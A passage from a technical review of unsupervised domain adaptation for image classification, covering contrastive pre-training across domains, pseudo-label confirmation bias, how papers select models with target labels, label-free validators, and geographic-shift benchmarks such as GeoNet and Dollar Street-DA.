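The theorem assumes that training finds the best classifier under the stability constraint. FixMatch only penalises unstable predictions, so a confident mistake like the dark mug's might remain even when all the links are present. Cai and colleagues ran FixMatch with an extra step that pushes the predicted class proportions towards those of the labelled images. SENTRY's reward for varied predictions has a similar effect. The theory allows for a change in class proportions, but these additions can push predictions away from the new proportions.

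### Features that transfer while the domains stay apart

Labels can spread between domains even when the domains are easy to tell apart. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, found clear evidence of this in contrastive pre-training, where a network learns without labels to give two altered copies of one image similar features and random pairs of images different ones. Shen and colleagues pre-trained on source and target images together and then trained on the source labels.

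They measured how separate the domains were by training classifiers to tell which of two domains an image of a given class came from. On DomainNet, the classifiers' error was 7.5 per cent with the contrastive features and 13.6 per cent with DANN's. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the domains were still easy to tell apart even with DANN. Yet the contrastive method averaged 44.9 per cent target accuracy, close to DANN's 45.8 and well above the 37.7 of a source-only model trained with the same strong alterations. This shows that features can transfer between clearly separate domains, but not that separation helps.

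Their explanation uses four images: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. The sketches have labels. Every pair of images has a weight, the probability that altering one original at random produces both. Let ρ be the weight between an image and itself, α the weight between images of the same class in different domains, β between different classes in the same domain, and γ between images that differ in both. (This γ has nothing to do with the teacher's margin.)

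The features learned from these weights are combinations of a few patterns over the four images. One pattern is the same for every image, so it is useless for classification. The strength of the other three depends on the weights, and a network limited to three features keeps the constant pattern and the two strongest others. The last two columns use invented weights, with β = 0.03 and γ = 0.02 in both.

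| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength, α = 0.04, ρ = 0.16 | Strength, α = 0.01, ρ = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | + | + | − | − | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | 0.11 | 0.17 |

When α, the strength of the link between clock sketches and clock photos, is 0.04, the network keeps the domain and class patterns. The domains remain perfectly distinguishable, but along a different direction from the classes. A classifier trained on the sketches learns that clocks are "+" on the class pattern, which also holds for the photos. When α falls to 0.01, the mixed pattern displaces the class pattern, and the same classifier gets every photo wrong. The condition for success is that α and β both exceed γ, and ρ exceeds both α and β.

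Shen and colleagues also removed links between domains in real data. On Living-17, a BREEDS dataset of animals, they pre-trained only on the images that a domain classifier found easiest to assign to a domain, which presumably do the least to connect the domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. Across 12 pairs of DomainNet domains, a formula built from α/γ and β/γ accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in accuracy gains, although its two parameters were fitted to only those 12 points. Adding unlabelled images from DomainNet's other domains raised average accuracy to 51.7 per cent. That fits the idea of a bridging dataset, but more training images might have helped anyway.

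Researchers disagree about how strong the links must be. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Separability*, argue that the analysis by Cai and colleagues requires a photo of a dog to be more closely connected to a sketch of a dog than to a photo of a cat, which they think is unrealistic for distant domains such as DomainNet's. Their own proof for contrastive features requires only that the dog photo be more closely connected to a sketch of a dog than to a sketch of a cat.

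The estimates by Shen and colleagues partly support the criticism. They measured connection by how often a classifier confused two groups of altered images. On Living-17, confusion was greater between domains (36.6 per cent) than between classes (21.4 per cent), as the stronger condition requires. On DomainNet, it was lower between domains (27.4 per cent) than between classes (32.9 per cent), but the order reversed when they repeated the measurement by fine-tuning CLIP, a large pretrained network. If the first estimates are right, they would help explain why FixMatch beats matching on BREEDS but trails MDD on Office-Home and VisDA, where the domains differ mainly in style.

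Cai and colleagues suggest that matching may help build the links by bringing domains of different styles close enough for labels to spread. On Office-Home, training with MDD and then with FixMatch raised average accuracy from 68.0 to 69.6 per cent, a small gain in the direction they predicted.

### Confident mistakes

The dark mug is an example of what *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) calls confirmation bias. A network that trains on its own wrong predictions becomes more confident in them and then harder to correct. The confidence threshold can make this worse because it lets confident mistakes through.

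Liu, Wang and Long (2021), in *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, measured how domain shift distorts pseudo-labels on VisDA. When source and target came from the same distribution, pseudo-labels and true labels had nearly the same class proportions. Under the shift from renderings to photographs, four of the twelve classes rarely appeared among the pseudo-labels. The total variation distance between predicted and true proportions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all classes, stayed at about 0.26 throughout training. At least that share of the pseudo-labels had to be wrong, which limited their accuracy to about 74 per cent even as individual labels improved.

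Confidence also became less useful for filtering out wrong pseudo-labels. Without a shift, a randomly chosen correct pseudo-label had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 89 per cent of the time. With the shift, this fell to 78 per cent; chance would be 50 per cent.

Liu and colleagues use the source labels to check the target pseudo-labels. They train a second classifier on the pseudo-labels alone, then adjust the features so that this classifier also does well on the source. They reason that a classifier trained on wrong pseudo-labels should fail on images whose labels are known. They report better results than earlier methods on 23 of 25 tasks, but their guarantee assumes that the two domains have the same class proportions.

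### Checking expansion without target labels

Expansion is a property of all the images a domain could produce, so a finite sample can't show it directly. Wei and colleagues point out that the images in a training set are so far apart that their neighbourhoods don't overlap. They therefore tested the idea on pictures from BigGAN, an image generator, because they could search everything it could produce. Misclassified images had correctly classified neighbours close by, while the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. This makes expansion plausible for the generator's pictures, but doesn't establish it for pairs of domains such as a catalogue and its customers' snapshots, where neighbouring images have to link one domain to the other.

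With target labels, a shop could make a rougher check. Shen and colleagues, for example, estimate connections by first sorting the images of both domains by class. A shop with only unlabelled snapshots can't do this. It also can't use the network's confidence to tell whether an island exists, because the network classified the dark mug in the example as a kettle with 0.96 confidence.

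## Do the gains survive equal baselines and tuning without target labels?

Every adaptation method has hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers must choose. DANN needs a weight for the domain loss, FixMatch needs a confidence threshold, and both need a learning rate and a point at which to stop training. Researchers usually train many models with different hyperparameters, save copies of each network during training (checkpoints), and keep the checkpoint with the best score.

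In ordinary supervised learning, researchers choose a checkpoint by its accuracy on labelled images held out from training. A shop that adapts a model from studio pictures to customers' snapshots has no labelled snapshots, so it can't measure accuracy on them. It can measure accuracy on held-out studio pictures, but a model can do well on those and badly on snapshots. Benchmarks do have target labels, and a researcher can use them to choose the best checkpoint, but the published accuracy is then for a model that a real user couldn't have identified.

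### How papers choose their models

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) examined 49 UDA papers published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. Official code was available for 35. For 30 of these, the code selects models by their accuracy on the target labels, and for three more it uses target labels in part. Only 11 of the 35 papers named their selection method, and the code matched the description in just two. Six papers claimed to use one of three label-free methods, but the code for five of them used target labels, and the code for the sixth used a different label-free score.

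Selecting models by target accuracy raises the reported score even without adaptation. In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) trained source-only models with ten learning rates on each of 21 tasks. The checkpoints with the best source accuracy averaged 63.5 per cent on the target, while those with the best target accuracy averaged 65.6, a gain of 2.1 points from selection alone. An author who tunes a new method on target labels but copies the source-only score from an older paper may credit the method with a gain that comes from selection.

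Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024), in *UDA-Bench*, also criticise testing on the target images used for training, which they find in most work on Office-Home and on CUB200, a bird dataset. They instead set aside 10 per cent of the images for testing. Testing on the training images seems to have a small effect. When Musgrave and colleagues compared protocols on Office-Home, top-1 accuracy on the target training images averaged 67.9 per cent, and per-class accuracy on held-out images averaged 66.5 per cent.

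### Unequal baselines

A source-only model should score about the same in every paper that uses the same data and network. Kalluri and colleagues took the public code for several UDA methods, switched off every adaptation loss, and trained on the source alone. The resulting accuracies varied significantly. The code for these methods differs in ways that may be sensible but are not part of adaptation. MDD's code has a deeper classifier, MCC's adds a normalisation layer, CDAN's tests on ten crops of each image, and the code for AdaMatch, a self-training method, alters source images more heavily.

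Source-only baselines can differ greatly between papers. *SENTRY* lists a source-only ResNet-50 at 46.1 per cent on Office-Home, while Musgrave and colleagues got 62.6 with the same architecture. Their stricter protocol should have lowered the score slightly, so it can't explain the difference. Newer ImageNet weights and a better-trained classifier are likely causes, though Musgrave and colleagues did not isolate their effects. SENTRY's 72.2 per cent is a gain of 26 points over the first baseline and less than 10 over the second. The second comparison is probably unfair to SENTRY, which might also have scored higher from a better starting point.

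Musgrave and colleagues re-ran algorithms from 20 papers on 19 tasks from MNIST-M, Office-31 and Office-Home, starting every algorithm from the same source-only network. For each algorithm and task, they tried 100 random hyperparameter settings on each of two feature layers, then ran the best setting four more times. They selected settings with target labels, as most papers do, so this experiment equalised the baselines and tuning effort but did not test tuning without target labels.

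The table compares the leads reported in 2021 papers with those in the re-run. Each figure is for the task with the largest lead, in percentage points.

| Lead of the best method | Office-31, reported | Office-31, re-run | Office-Home, reported | Office-Home, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over source-only | 26.5 | 16.4 | 32.5 | 12.7 |
| Over DANN | 15.7 | 5.6 | 20.3 | 7.9 |

The average leads are even smaller. Over the 12 Office-Home tasks, the source-only model scored 62.6 per cent, DANN scored 65.7 and MCC, the best method, scored 69.8. Seven of the 29 methods and combinations did worse than the source-only model, including MCD at 61.9. The ranking also depended on the dataset. On MNIST-M, DANN scored 93.8 per cent and MCC only 63.1, against 57.7 for the source-only model.

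These results probably understate some methods. Musgrave and colleagues used the same optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule for every algorithm, and acknowledge that some may need other settings. SymNets averaged 83.1 per cent on Office-31 in their tests, while Ringwald and Stiefelhagen had reached 88.2 there.

### A re-run from 2025

Chaddad, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification*, re-ran several methods and printed a figure in brackets after each accuracy. That figure is their own result minus the published one, so a positive number means that the method did better than its published score. DSAN applies a form of MMD within each class, BNM trains a network to make confident and varied predictions, and SSRT is a self-training method built on a transformer, a newer type of network. These are their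 averages on Office-Home:

| Method | Published | Re-run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 57.6 | 63.1 | +5.5 |
| DSAN | 67.6 | 65.6 | −2.0 |
| BNM | 67.9 | 66.6 | −1.3 |
| SSRT | 85.4 | 72.4 | −13.0 |

DANN improved and the newer methods declined, so BNM's lead over DANN shrank from 10.3 points to 3.5. This agrees with the earlier finding that published comparisons underrate DANN.

The two largest differences in the study are weaker evidence about the methods. Chaddad and colleagues trained SSRT on batches of four images and link its drop on Office-Home to the small batch size, so the result doesn't refute the published score. On Office-31, SSRT matched its published average of 91.6. DAN gained 11 points on Office-31, but its published scores include 68.5 per cent from Amazon to webcam, reached with AlexNet. The re-run used ResNet-50, and most of the gain is probably due to the stronger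 network.

Comparisons between methods that use different networks have the same problem. Kalluri and colleagues found that PMTrans, a recent method designed for transformers, scored below the older CDAN on DomainNet when both used the same transformer. On DomainNet's photograph-to-clip-art task, a source-only transformer scored 55.5 per cent, slightly above the 54.5 per cent of the best ResNet-50 result with adaptation that they cite.

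### What validators compute

A validator replaces target accuracy with a score that needs no target labels. The table describes the main ones.

| Validator | What it computes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Accuracy on held-out source images | Ignores the target |
| Entropy | Average uncertainty of the target predictions, where lower is better | Rewards confident mistakes |
| Information maximisation (IM) | Variety of all the target predictions together, minus their average uncertainty | Favours equal class proportions |
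| BNM | The sum of the singular values of the table of predictions, which is large when they are confident and varied | Slow on large datasets with many classes |
| Deep embedded validation (DEV) | Loss on source images, with more weight on those that a domain classifier finds target-like | Can produce extreme scores |
| Soft neighbourhood density (SND) | How densely target images cluster with their neighbours in feature space | Rewards a single cluster that holds every image |
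| ClassAMI | Agreement between clusters of features and predicted classes | Misleads if clusters don't follow classes |
| Reverse validation | Source accuracy of a second model, adapted back from the pseudo-labelled target to the source | Doubles the training time |

The weakness of IM matters most when class proportions shift. Suppose the shop's target has 900 mugs and 100 kettles. A model that labels them all correctly with full confidence scores 0.33. A model that labels 500 as mugs and 500 as kettles with full confidence scores 0.69, the highest possible score for two classes, although it makes at least 400 mistakes. IM would therefore select the kind of model that perfect feature matching produces on this target.

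Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, proposed SND because entropy can't detect when adaptation breaks up groups of similar images. In one Office-Home experiment, where the target lacked some of the source classes, entropy selected a DANN model with 35.1 per cent accuracy, and SND selected one with 70.8. SND works as follows:

1. For each target image, compute how similar its predicted class probabilities are to those of every other target image.
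2. Convert the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, in a way that makes distant images count for almost nothing.
3. Take the entropy of these probabilities, which is high when an image has many equally close neighbours.
4. Average over all target images, and select the model with the highest result.

If ten photos form two tight groups, five of mugs and five of kettles, each photo has four close neighbours, so SND is log 4, or 1.39. If bad training splits the groups into pairs, SND falls to 0. But if training merges all ten photos into one group, SND rises to log 9, or 2.20, which counts as a better score even though the model can no longer tell mugs from kettles. Saito and colleagues acknowledge this failure and found it hard to detect with any validator.

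### What validators cost

SND did well in tests by Saito and colleagues. They tuned four methods on four tasks, trying four or five values of one hyperparameter for each method and choosing when to stop training. The models selected by SND averaged 74.3 per cent, compared with 71.1 for those selected by source accuracy. The best available models averaged 75.5 and the worst 66.4.

Musgrave and colleagues set a harder test, using validators to choose among all algorithms and hyperparameters at once. On all six Office-31 tasks, SND selected a model with 3.2 per cent accuracy, equivalent to random guessing among 31 classes. The wider search probably explains the difference, because it also produced collapsed models, which SND scores highly. Discarding every model whose source accuracy fell below 98 per cent of the source-only model's did not help SND.

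The same filter did help DEV, but the models it selected still scored far below the best available ones. Over 11 tasks, DEV's selections averaged 67.5 per cent, compared with 82.4 for the best models. IM's selections averaged 68.7, compared with 82.6. The source-only model averaged 71.5 on these tasks, though it was measured on held-out images rather than the target training images. A user who let either validator choose both the method and its hyperparameters would probably have done better not to adapt. These gaps of about 14 points are also far larger than the differences between most of the algorithms.

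Musgrave and colleagues got better results when they fixed the algorithm in advance and used a validator only to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints. MCC tuned with DEV, for example, lost 3.3 points on average.

### The ranking over a million checkpoints

In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) tested this more thoroughly by training ten algorithms with 100 hyperparameter settings each on 31 tasks and saving 20 checkpoints per run. On 19 of the tasks they did this for two feature layers, for a total of 1,000,000 checkpoints. They calculated 35 variants of eight validators for every checkpoint and ranked the validators by how well their scores agreed with target accuracy. The ranking gave extra weight to the top checkpoints because a user keeps only the best one.

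No validator worked best for every algorithm. ClassAMI, introduced in this study, was best for MCC, BNM and IM, and BNM's own score was best for ATDOC, a pseudo-label method. For the other six algorithms, including DANN, CDAN and MMD, no validator beat source accuracy. Even with its best validator, each algorithm scored on average 1.7 to 6.3 points lower than with selection by target labels.

The table shows this effect for DANN, tuned with source accuracy, and MCC, tuned with ClassAMI. Each figure averages the per-task accuracies that Musgrave and colleagues report for the five top-scoring runs. DomainNet126 is a 126-class subset of DomainNet.

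| Dataset | Source-only | DANN, target labels | DANN, validator | MCC, target labels | MCC, validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.6 | 92.2 | 57.6 | 69.0 | 49.9 |
| Office-31 | 82.9 | 87.6 | 83.6 | 88.7 | 84.9 |
| Office-Home | 63.0 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 71.4 | 68.2 |
| DomainNet126 | 50.3 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 61.6 | 60.9 |

DANN's gain almost disappears when it is tuned without target labels. On DomainNet126, source accuracy was highest at the checkpoint from before adaptation began, so selecting by it returns the source-only model. The same was true of all six algorithms tuned this way. MCC kept 10.6 of its 11.3 points of gain on DomainNet126 and about 5 of 8 on Office-Home, and it beat the source-only model on 30 of the 31 tasks. The choice of method therefore matters more without target labels, as MCC's lead over DANN on DomainNet126 grows from 4.4 points when target labels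 are used for tuning to 10.6 when validators that don't need them are used.

These figures still slightly overstate how well the validators work. Musgrave and colleagues used true target accuracy to match each algorithm with its best validator on Office-31, Office-Home and DomainNet126, the same datasets on which they report the results. This isn't possible on a new problem without target labels. They left only MNIST-M out of the matching, because it was an outlier and used a different network. On that dataset, only one of the ten algorithms beat the source-only model, by about a point, although DANN and CDAN both exceeded 91 per cent when checkpoints were chosen using target labels.

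### Fifteen validators in three settings

Ericsson and colleagues used separate target images for adaptation, validation and testing. They tested ten algorithms and 15 validators in three settings. In the first, ordinary UDA, they ran six of the algorithms on 21 tasks, with ten hyperparameter settings per algorithm.

Some of the gain survives in their best pairings. MCC averaged 69.7 per cent when they tuned it with V-measure, which, like ClassAMI, rates the quality of clusters. The source-only model scored 63.5 and MCC tuned on target labels scored 72.4, so tuning with V-measure preserved about 70 per cent of the gain. DANN kept much less of its gain, scoring 64.6 with V-measure and 68.3 with target labels. V-measure also had the strongest correlation with target accuracy, at 0.65.

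Most validators did worse than this. For nine of the 15, the average score over the six algorithms was below the source-only score. Validators gave better results when Ericsson and colleagues computed them on target images not used for adaptation, although this leaves fewer images to adapt to.

In the second setting, the method adapts a trained source model without access to the source images, as might be necessary when a company cannot share them. Ericsson and colleagues included the unadapted model among the candidates, so a good validator could always avoid negative transfer. On Office-Home, the unadapted model scored 56.5 per cent. The models selected by V-measure beat it with all three algorithms and reached 62.7 per cent with the best one, but those selected by another cluster score averaged 1.6 per cent with one algorithm.

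The third setting, test-time adaptation, adjusts the model to each batch of test images as it arrives. The TENT algorithm raised accuracy on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 70.6 per cent to about 84 with most validators. On Office-Home, where the shifts are more realistic, the unadapted model scored 57.0 per cent and no combination of algorithm and validator beat it. Even when tuned on target labels, TENT reached only 57.2. Success on corrupted images is therefore weak evidence of success on harder shifts.

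### Whether weak validators are a separate problem

These results count partly against the validators rather than the algorithms. DANN produced models that averaged 57.2 per cent on DomainNet126, but selecting by source accuracy missed them, and a better validator might recover that gain. When models were selected using target labels, MCC beat the source-only model on all 31 tasks, so its gains are not an artefact of weak baselines. Validators can also improve, as ClassAMI outperformed the older ones for three algorithms.

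How easy tuning is depends partly on the algorithm. In the UDA experiments of Ericsson and colleagues, 48 per cent of BNM's checkpoints beat the source-only model, compared with 25 per cent for DANN and 15 per cent for MCD. Even a poor validator therefore has a fair chance of picking a useful BNM checkpoint, while MCD needs a good validator.

Tuning can also change which method looks better. Saito and colleagues compared AdaptSeg and ADVENT, two methods for labelling every pixel of a street scene. ADVENT led by 3.2 points with the best hyperparameters for each method, and by 0.7 points with hyperparameters selected using SND. With hyperparameters selected using entropy, AdaptSeg led by 3.7 points. They recommend that researchers designing a method consider how users will tune it.

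Validators face the same limit as the algorithms. A validator would give a model the same score at both of the post offices that read the hooked stroke differently, although the model must misread the stroke at one of them. Every validator therefore needs its own assumption about how source and target are related, and may fail on the same problems as the algorithm.

The shop could label a few snapshots for tuning. With 100 labels it would notice a collapsed model, but a three-point difference between two good models would amount to only three photographs. Musgrave and colleagues object that anyone with target labels should train on them, which makes the problem semi-supervised. Saito and colleagues think a small labelled set may be reasonable for methods that no validator can tune, if the paper discusses it clearly. For a fair comparison, the baseline would then have to use those labels too.

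Another option is to keep the default hyperparameters from the original papers, as Kalluri and colleagues did in *UDA-Bench* to save computing time. This requires no target labels from the shop. But most of the code that Musgrave and colleagues examined selects models by target accuracy, so many defaults were probably chosen using the target labels of Office-31 and similar benchmarks, and they may suit the shop's snapshots less well.

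## Do the gains survive a change of country?

A classifier trained on American photographs and then used in Japan faces a shift that the standard datasets mostly leave out. The images from both countries are ordinary photographs, so their style hardly changes, but the mailboxes, kitchens and streets in them look different.

On GeoNet, the largest benchmark for this kind of shift, every adaptation method tested in the original paper did worse than the source-only model. On two smaller benchmarks, Dollar Street-DA and GeoYFCC-DA, distribution matching made almost no difference, but a simple form of self-training gained a few points.

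### Photographs from the USA and Asia

Kalluri and colleagues took GeoNet's images from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that records where many pictures were taken. They sorted the images into two domains, the USA and Asia, and built three benchmarks.

GeoPlaces has 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens, castles and railway stations. Its classes come from Places-205, a collection with human-checked labels, which yielded about 190,000 images from the USA but only 27,000 from Asia. To get more Asian images, Kalluri and colleagues searched Flickr for the scene names in English and six other languages, including Hindi, Korean and Japanese. They kept pictures from Asia whose tags matched exactly one scene, and used that scene as the label. These roughly 190,000 Flickr images became the Asian training set, and the 27,000 from Places-205 became the Asian test set.

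GeoImNet has 600 object classes, each with at least 20 images in each of its two domains, the USA and Asia. The images come from WebVision, which was collected by searching the web for ImageNet's class names. Kalluri and colleagues dropped images that matched several classes, checked the test images by hand and removed training images that closely resembled test images. They also removed 100 ambiguous classes, such as "prey" and "flash", from an initial 700. Removing these classes raised the accuracy of a model trained and tested on American images from 46.6 to 56.4 per cent. The drop in accuracy from American to Asian images grew slightly, from 16.9 to 19.4 points, so the ambiguous classes don't explain it.

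For each domain, GeoUniDA uses the 200 ImageNet classes with the most pictures, and the two domains share only 62 classes. A method must also recognise when a target image belongs to none of the source classes.

| Benchmark | Classes | USA, training | USA, test | Asia, training | Asia, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoPlaces | 205 | 178,110 | 17,234 | 187,426 | 26,923 |
| GeoImNet | 600 | 154,908 | 16,784 | 68,722 | 9,636 |
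| GeoUniDA | 62 shared, 138 unique to each domain | 100,136 | 25,034 | 33,912 | 8,478 |

Most of the Asian images come from Japan, India, Korea, China and Taiwan. Kalluri and colleagues warn that Americans dominate Flickr. Some of the Asian images may therefore have been taken by visitors, which could make the shift look smaller than the one a shop in Asia would face.

### How much of the drop comes from class proportions

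A ResNet-50 trained on American scenes correctly classified 56.35 per cent of new American scenes, 36.27 per cent of Asian scenes and 32.20 per cent of a further set of 8,358 African scenes. On objects, the American model scored 56.35 per cent on American images and 36.98 per cent on Asian ones. The identical 56.35 for scenes and objects could be a coincidence or a copying error. Kalluri and colleagues repeated the scene test for *UDA-Bench* and got 57.17 per cent on American scenes and 36.12 per cent on Asian ones, so the scene figures look sound.

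GeoNet attributes these drops to context shift, design shift and prior shift (a change in class proportions). For example, monasteries and outdoor markets are common in its Asian pictures, and baseball stadiums in its American ones. To remove prior shift, the paper builds a balanced subset with about 200 to 300 images per class, which meant dropping about a quarter of the classes.

| Benchmark | Version | USA test | Asia test | Drop |
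|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoPlaces | Original | 56.35 | 36.27 | 20.08 |
| GeoPlaces | Balanced | 55.52 | 42.60 | 12.92 |
| GeoImNet | Original | 56.35 | 36.98 | 19.37 |
| GeoImNet | Balanced | 52.72 | 37.30 | 15.42 |

Balancing removed 36 per cent of the drop on GeoPlaces and 20 per cent on GeoImNet. The GeoPlaces result is more convincing, because accuracy on Asian scenes rose by more than six points. On GeoImNet, accuracy in Asia hardly changed, and the drop shrank mainly because the model got worse on American images. These percentages are rough, because the balanced subset also has fewer classes and fewer training images, which also affect accuracy.

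The rest of the drop includes context and design shift, which the balanced test doesn't measure separately. Kalluri and colleagues looked for signs of each by grouping GeoImNet's classes. Food, such as ice cream and bottled water, looks much the same in both places and had the smallest drop. Animals also look the same but live in different surroundings, and their drop was large. Equipment and household objects, such as candles, brooms and sewing machines, vary in design, and their drop was also large.

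*Adapting Convolutional Neural Networks for Geographical Domain Shift* (Ostyakov and Nikolenko, 2019) describes the winning entry in a 2018 competition whose training images came mostly from North America and Western Europe and whose test images came from other places. After inspecting the images, Ostyakov and Nikolenko concluded that most classes looked much the same across regions and that accuracy fell mainly because the label proportions differed. They then retrained only the last layer of each network, using 1,000 labelled images from a distribution like the test set's. Their best single network's score rose from 0.24 to 0.36 on the competition's scale of 0 to 1.

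Retraining the last layer can correct for changes in appearance as well as class proportions. The competition used 7,178 tags and allowed several per image, so differences in tagging habits may also have contributed. Ostyakov and Nikolenko point to one street vehicle tagged "Vehicle" and a similar one without the tag. GeoNet's balanced subset tests the effect of class proportions more directly, and most of the drop remains.

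### Adaptation results on GeoNet

Kalluri and colleagues ran eight adaptation methods on GeoPlaces and GeoImNet in both directions, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows top-1 accuracy for DANN and for MemSAC, a more recent method that did best on three of the four tasks. The relative gains are calculated from these accuracies.

| Task | Source-only | DANN | MemSAC | Target-supervised | DANN, relative gain | MemSAC, relative gain |
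|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoPlaces, USA → Asia | 36.27 | 29.58 | 34.68 | 49.63 | −50% | −12% |
| GeoPlaces, Asia → USA | 21.03 | 16.59 | 15.75 | 56.35 | −13% | −15% |
| GeoImNet, USA → Asia | 36.98 | 32.88 | 36.71 | 60.37 | −18% | −1% |
| GeoImNet, Asia → USA | 40.43 | 38.42 | 40.34 | 56.35 | −13% | −1% |

None of the eight methods beat the source-only model on any task, in either top-1 or top-5 accuracy. Some losses were too small to matter, such as MemSAC's 0.09 points on GeoImNet from Asia to the USA, but others were large. MCD scored 25.60 per cent on GeoImNet from the USA to Asia, more than 11 points below the source-only model. MCC lost 6.2 points on GeoPlaces from the USA to Asia, although it kept nearly all of its gain on DomainNet126 when Musgrave and colleagues tuned it without target labels.

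Kalluri and colleagues also found that the pattern of accuracy drops across classes stayed mostly the same after adaptation with CDAN or ToAlign, another adversarial method. Without adaptation, mausoleums, assembly lines and kitchens had some of the largest drops from the USA to Asia.

*Tell, Don't Show!* (Kalluri, Majumder and Chandraker, 2024) reports GeoUniDA results for three methods designed for source and target domains whose classes only partly overlap. The best, DANCE, correctly classified 38.54 per cent of images from the shared classes, compared with 38.00 per cent for a source-only model that rejects uncertain images. The target-supervised score was 70.70 per cent, so DANCE closed less than 2 per cent of the gap between the source-only and target-supervised scores. The other two methods scored below the source-only model.

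### The contrast with DomainNet

Kalluri and colleagues report that the same methods achieve high relative gains on DomainNet. They show these only as bars in a chart, but other published figures give an idea of their size. On the task from photographs to clip art, a source-only ResNet-50 scored 44.85 per cent in *UDA-Bench*, and the best adapted ResNet-50 that Kalluri and colleagues cite there scored 54.5, a gain of 9.65 points. They don't give a target-supervised score for clip art, but it can't exceed 100 per cent, so the relative gain is at least 17 per cent. If the target-supervised score were 75, it would be 32 per cent. (The "relative gain" of 20 per cent in *UDA-Bench* is a share of the source-only accuracy, like the gains in *VisDA*.)

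The size of the shift doesn't explain this contrast. In *UDA-Bench*, a ResNet-50 lost 37 points going from photographs to clip art and 21 points going from American to Asian scenes. Adaptation therefore helped more with the larger shift. This fits the idea that matching can remove a change in drawing style, which affects all classes in similar ways, but works less well when each class changes differently.

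Results on DomainNet itself are less clear with stronger networks. In *Tell, Don't Show!*, Kalluri and colleagues report that a transformer trained only on source data averaged 60.4 per cent over 12 DomainNet tasks, against 59.1 for the adaptation method MemSAC and 69.6 for another, PMTrans. They copied the adaptation scores from an earlier paper, and some, such as 34.0 for MCD, are so low that they may come from weaker networks. Even so, whether adaptation shows a gain on DomainNet also depends on the network and the baseline.

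### Dollar Street-DA and GeoYFCC-DA

*Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2022) introduced two smaller benchmarks. One, Dollar Street-DA, uses photographs from the Dollar Street project of everyday objects in people's homes, such as toothbrushes, plates and cleaning equipment. Prabhu and colleagues removed categories that were too broad or subjective, such as "things I dream of having", which left 58 classes from 60 countries. The source has 2,930 images from North America and Europe, and the target has 8,813 from Africa, Asia and South America.

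*Adaptive Methods for Real-World Domain Generalization* (Dubey, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2021) introduced Geo-YFCC, a set of 1.1 million Flickr images from 62 countries. A program had labelled these images by matching their tags to ImageNet class names, so many labels were wrong. To make GeoYFCC-DA from this set, Prabhu and colleagues trained a network on the source images, kept only classes on which it exceeded 25 per cent accuracy, and inspected samples by hand. GeoYFCC-DA has 68 classes, with 24,100 source images from North America and 59,400 target images from Asia, South America and Australia.

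They compared MMD, DANN, SENTRY and a method of their own called selective self-training (SST), with ResNet-50 as the basis for all of them. SST works as follows:

1. Train a network on the labelled source images for 50 passes through the data.
2. Predict a class for each target image and keep the prediction as a pseudo-label if the network is at least 90 per cent confident.
3. Sample the target images so that each predicted class appears about equally often.
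4. Continue training on the source labels and the pseudo-labels together.

SST does not use SENTRY's vote among altered copies of an image. The table gives per-class average accuracy. The relative gains are again calculated from the scores.

| Method | Dollar Street-DA | Relative gain | GeoYFCC-DA | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 54.66 | | 42.88 | |
| DANN | 54.80 | 1% | 42.64 | −2% |
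| SENTRY | 55.73 | 8% | 42.58 | −2% |
| MMD | 55.77 | 8% | 43.53 | 5% |
| SST | 58.71 | 31% | 45.22 | 17% |
| Target-supervised | 67.73 | | 56.78 | |

The scores on Dollar Street-DA are averages over three runs, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.8 points. DANN's gain of 0.14 points is well within this noise, and the gains of about one point for MMD and SENTRY are borderline. SST's gain of four points is clearly larger than the noise. The GeoYFCC-DA scores are reported without standard deviations, so differences of a few tenths of a point there mean little.

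Part of SST's gain may come from its modified last layer rather than from the target images. This layer, which SENTRY also uses, compares the direction of an image's features with a stored direction for each class. The other models apparently use an ordinary last layer. SENTRY gained far less than SST, so the layer alone is unlikely to account for the four points. Testing a source-only model with the modified layer would have shown how much the layer contributes.

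Dubey and colleagues also found only small benefits on the full Geo-YFCC. They trained on images from 40 countries and tested on 15 others. Existing methods for learning features that are the same in every country either did worse than pooling all the training images or could not handle a dataset of this size. Their own method summarises some unlabelled images from the new country as an average feature vector and gives this to the classifier as an extra input. It improved on pooling by about 1 per cent.

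### Backgrounds and kinds of object

Both groups of researchers examined the errors with Grad-CAM, a technique that marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. In Dollar Street-DA, toothbrushes in the source are mostly in bathrooms, while those in the target also appear against walls and on roofs. In the examples that Prabhu and colleagues show, the adapted model often relied on such backgrounds and gave the wrong answer. Kalluri and colleagues show similar errors, such as a network that focused on the background of an Asian kitchen and called it an art studio. In another of their examples, the network focused on the oil lamp but labelled it a bouquet, which suggests design shift.

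These pictures make it plausible that the models rely on the background, but they are selected examples, and neither group counted how many errors fit this pattern. A stronger test would swap the backgrounds of target images and count how many predictions change. The background may distract a model from recognising a toothbrush, but Kalluri and colleagues point out that context can help a model recognise a scene. Ignoring the background would therefore not always be the right remedy.

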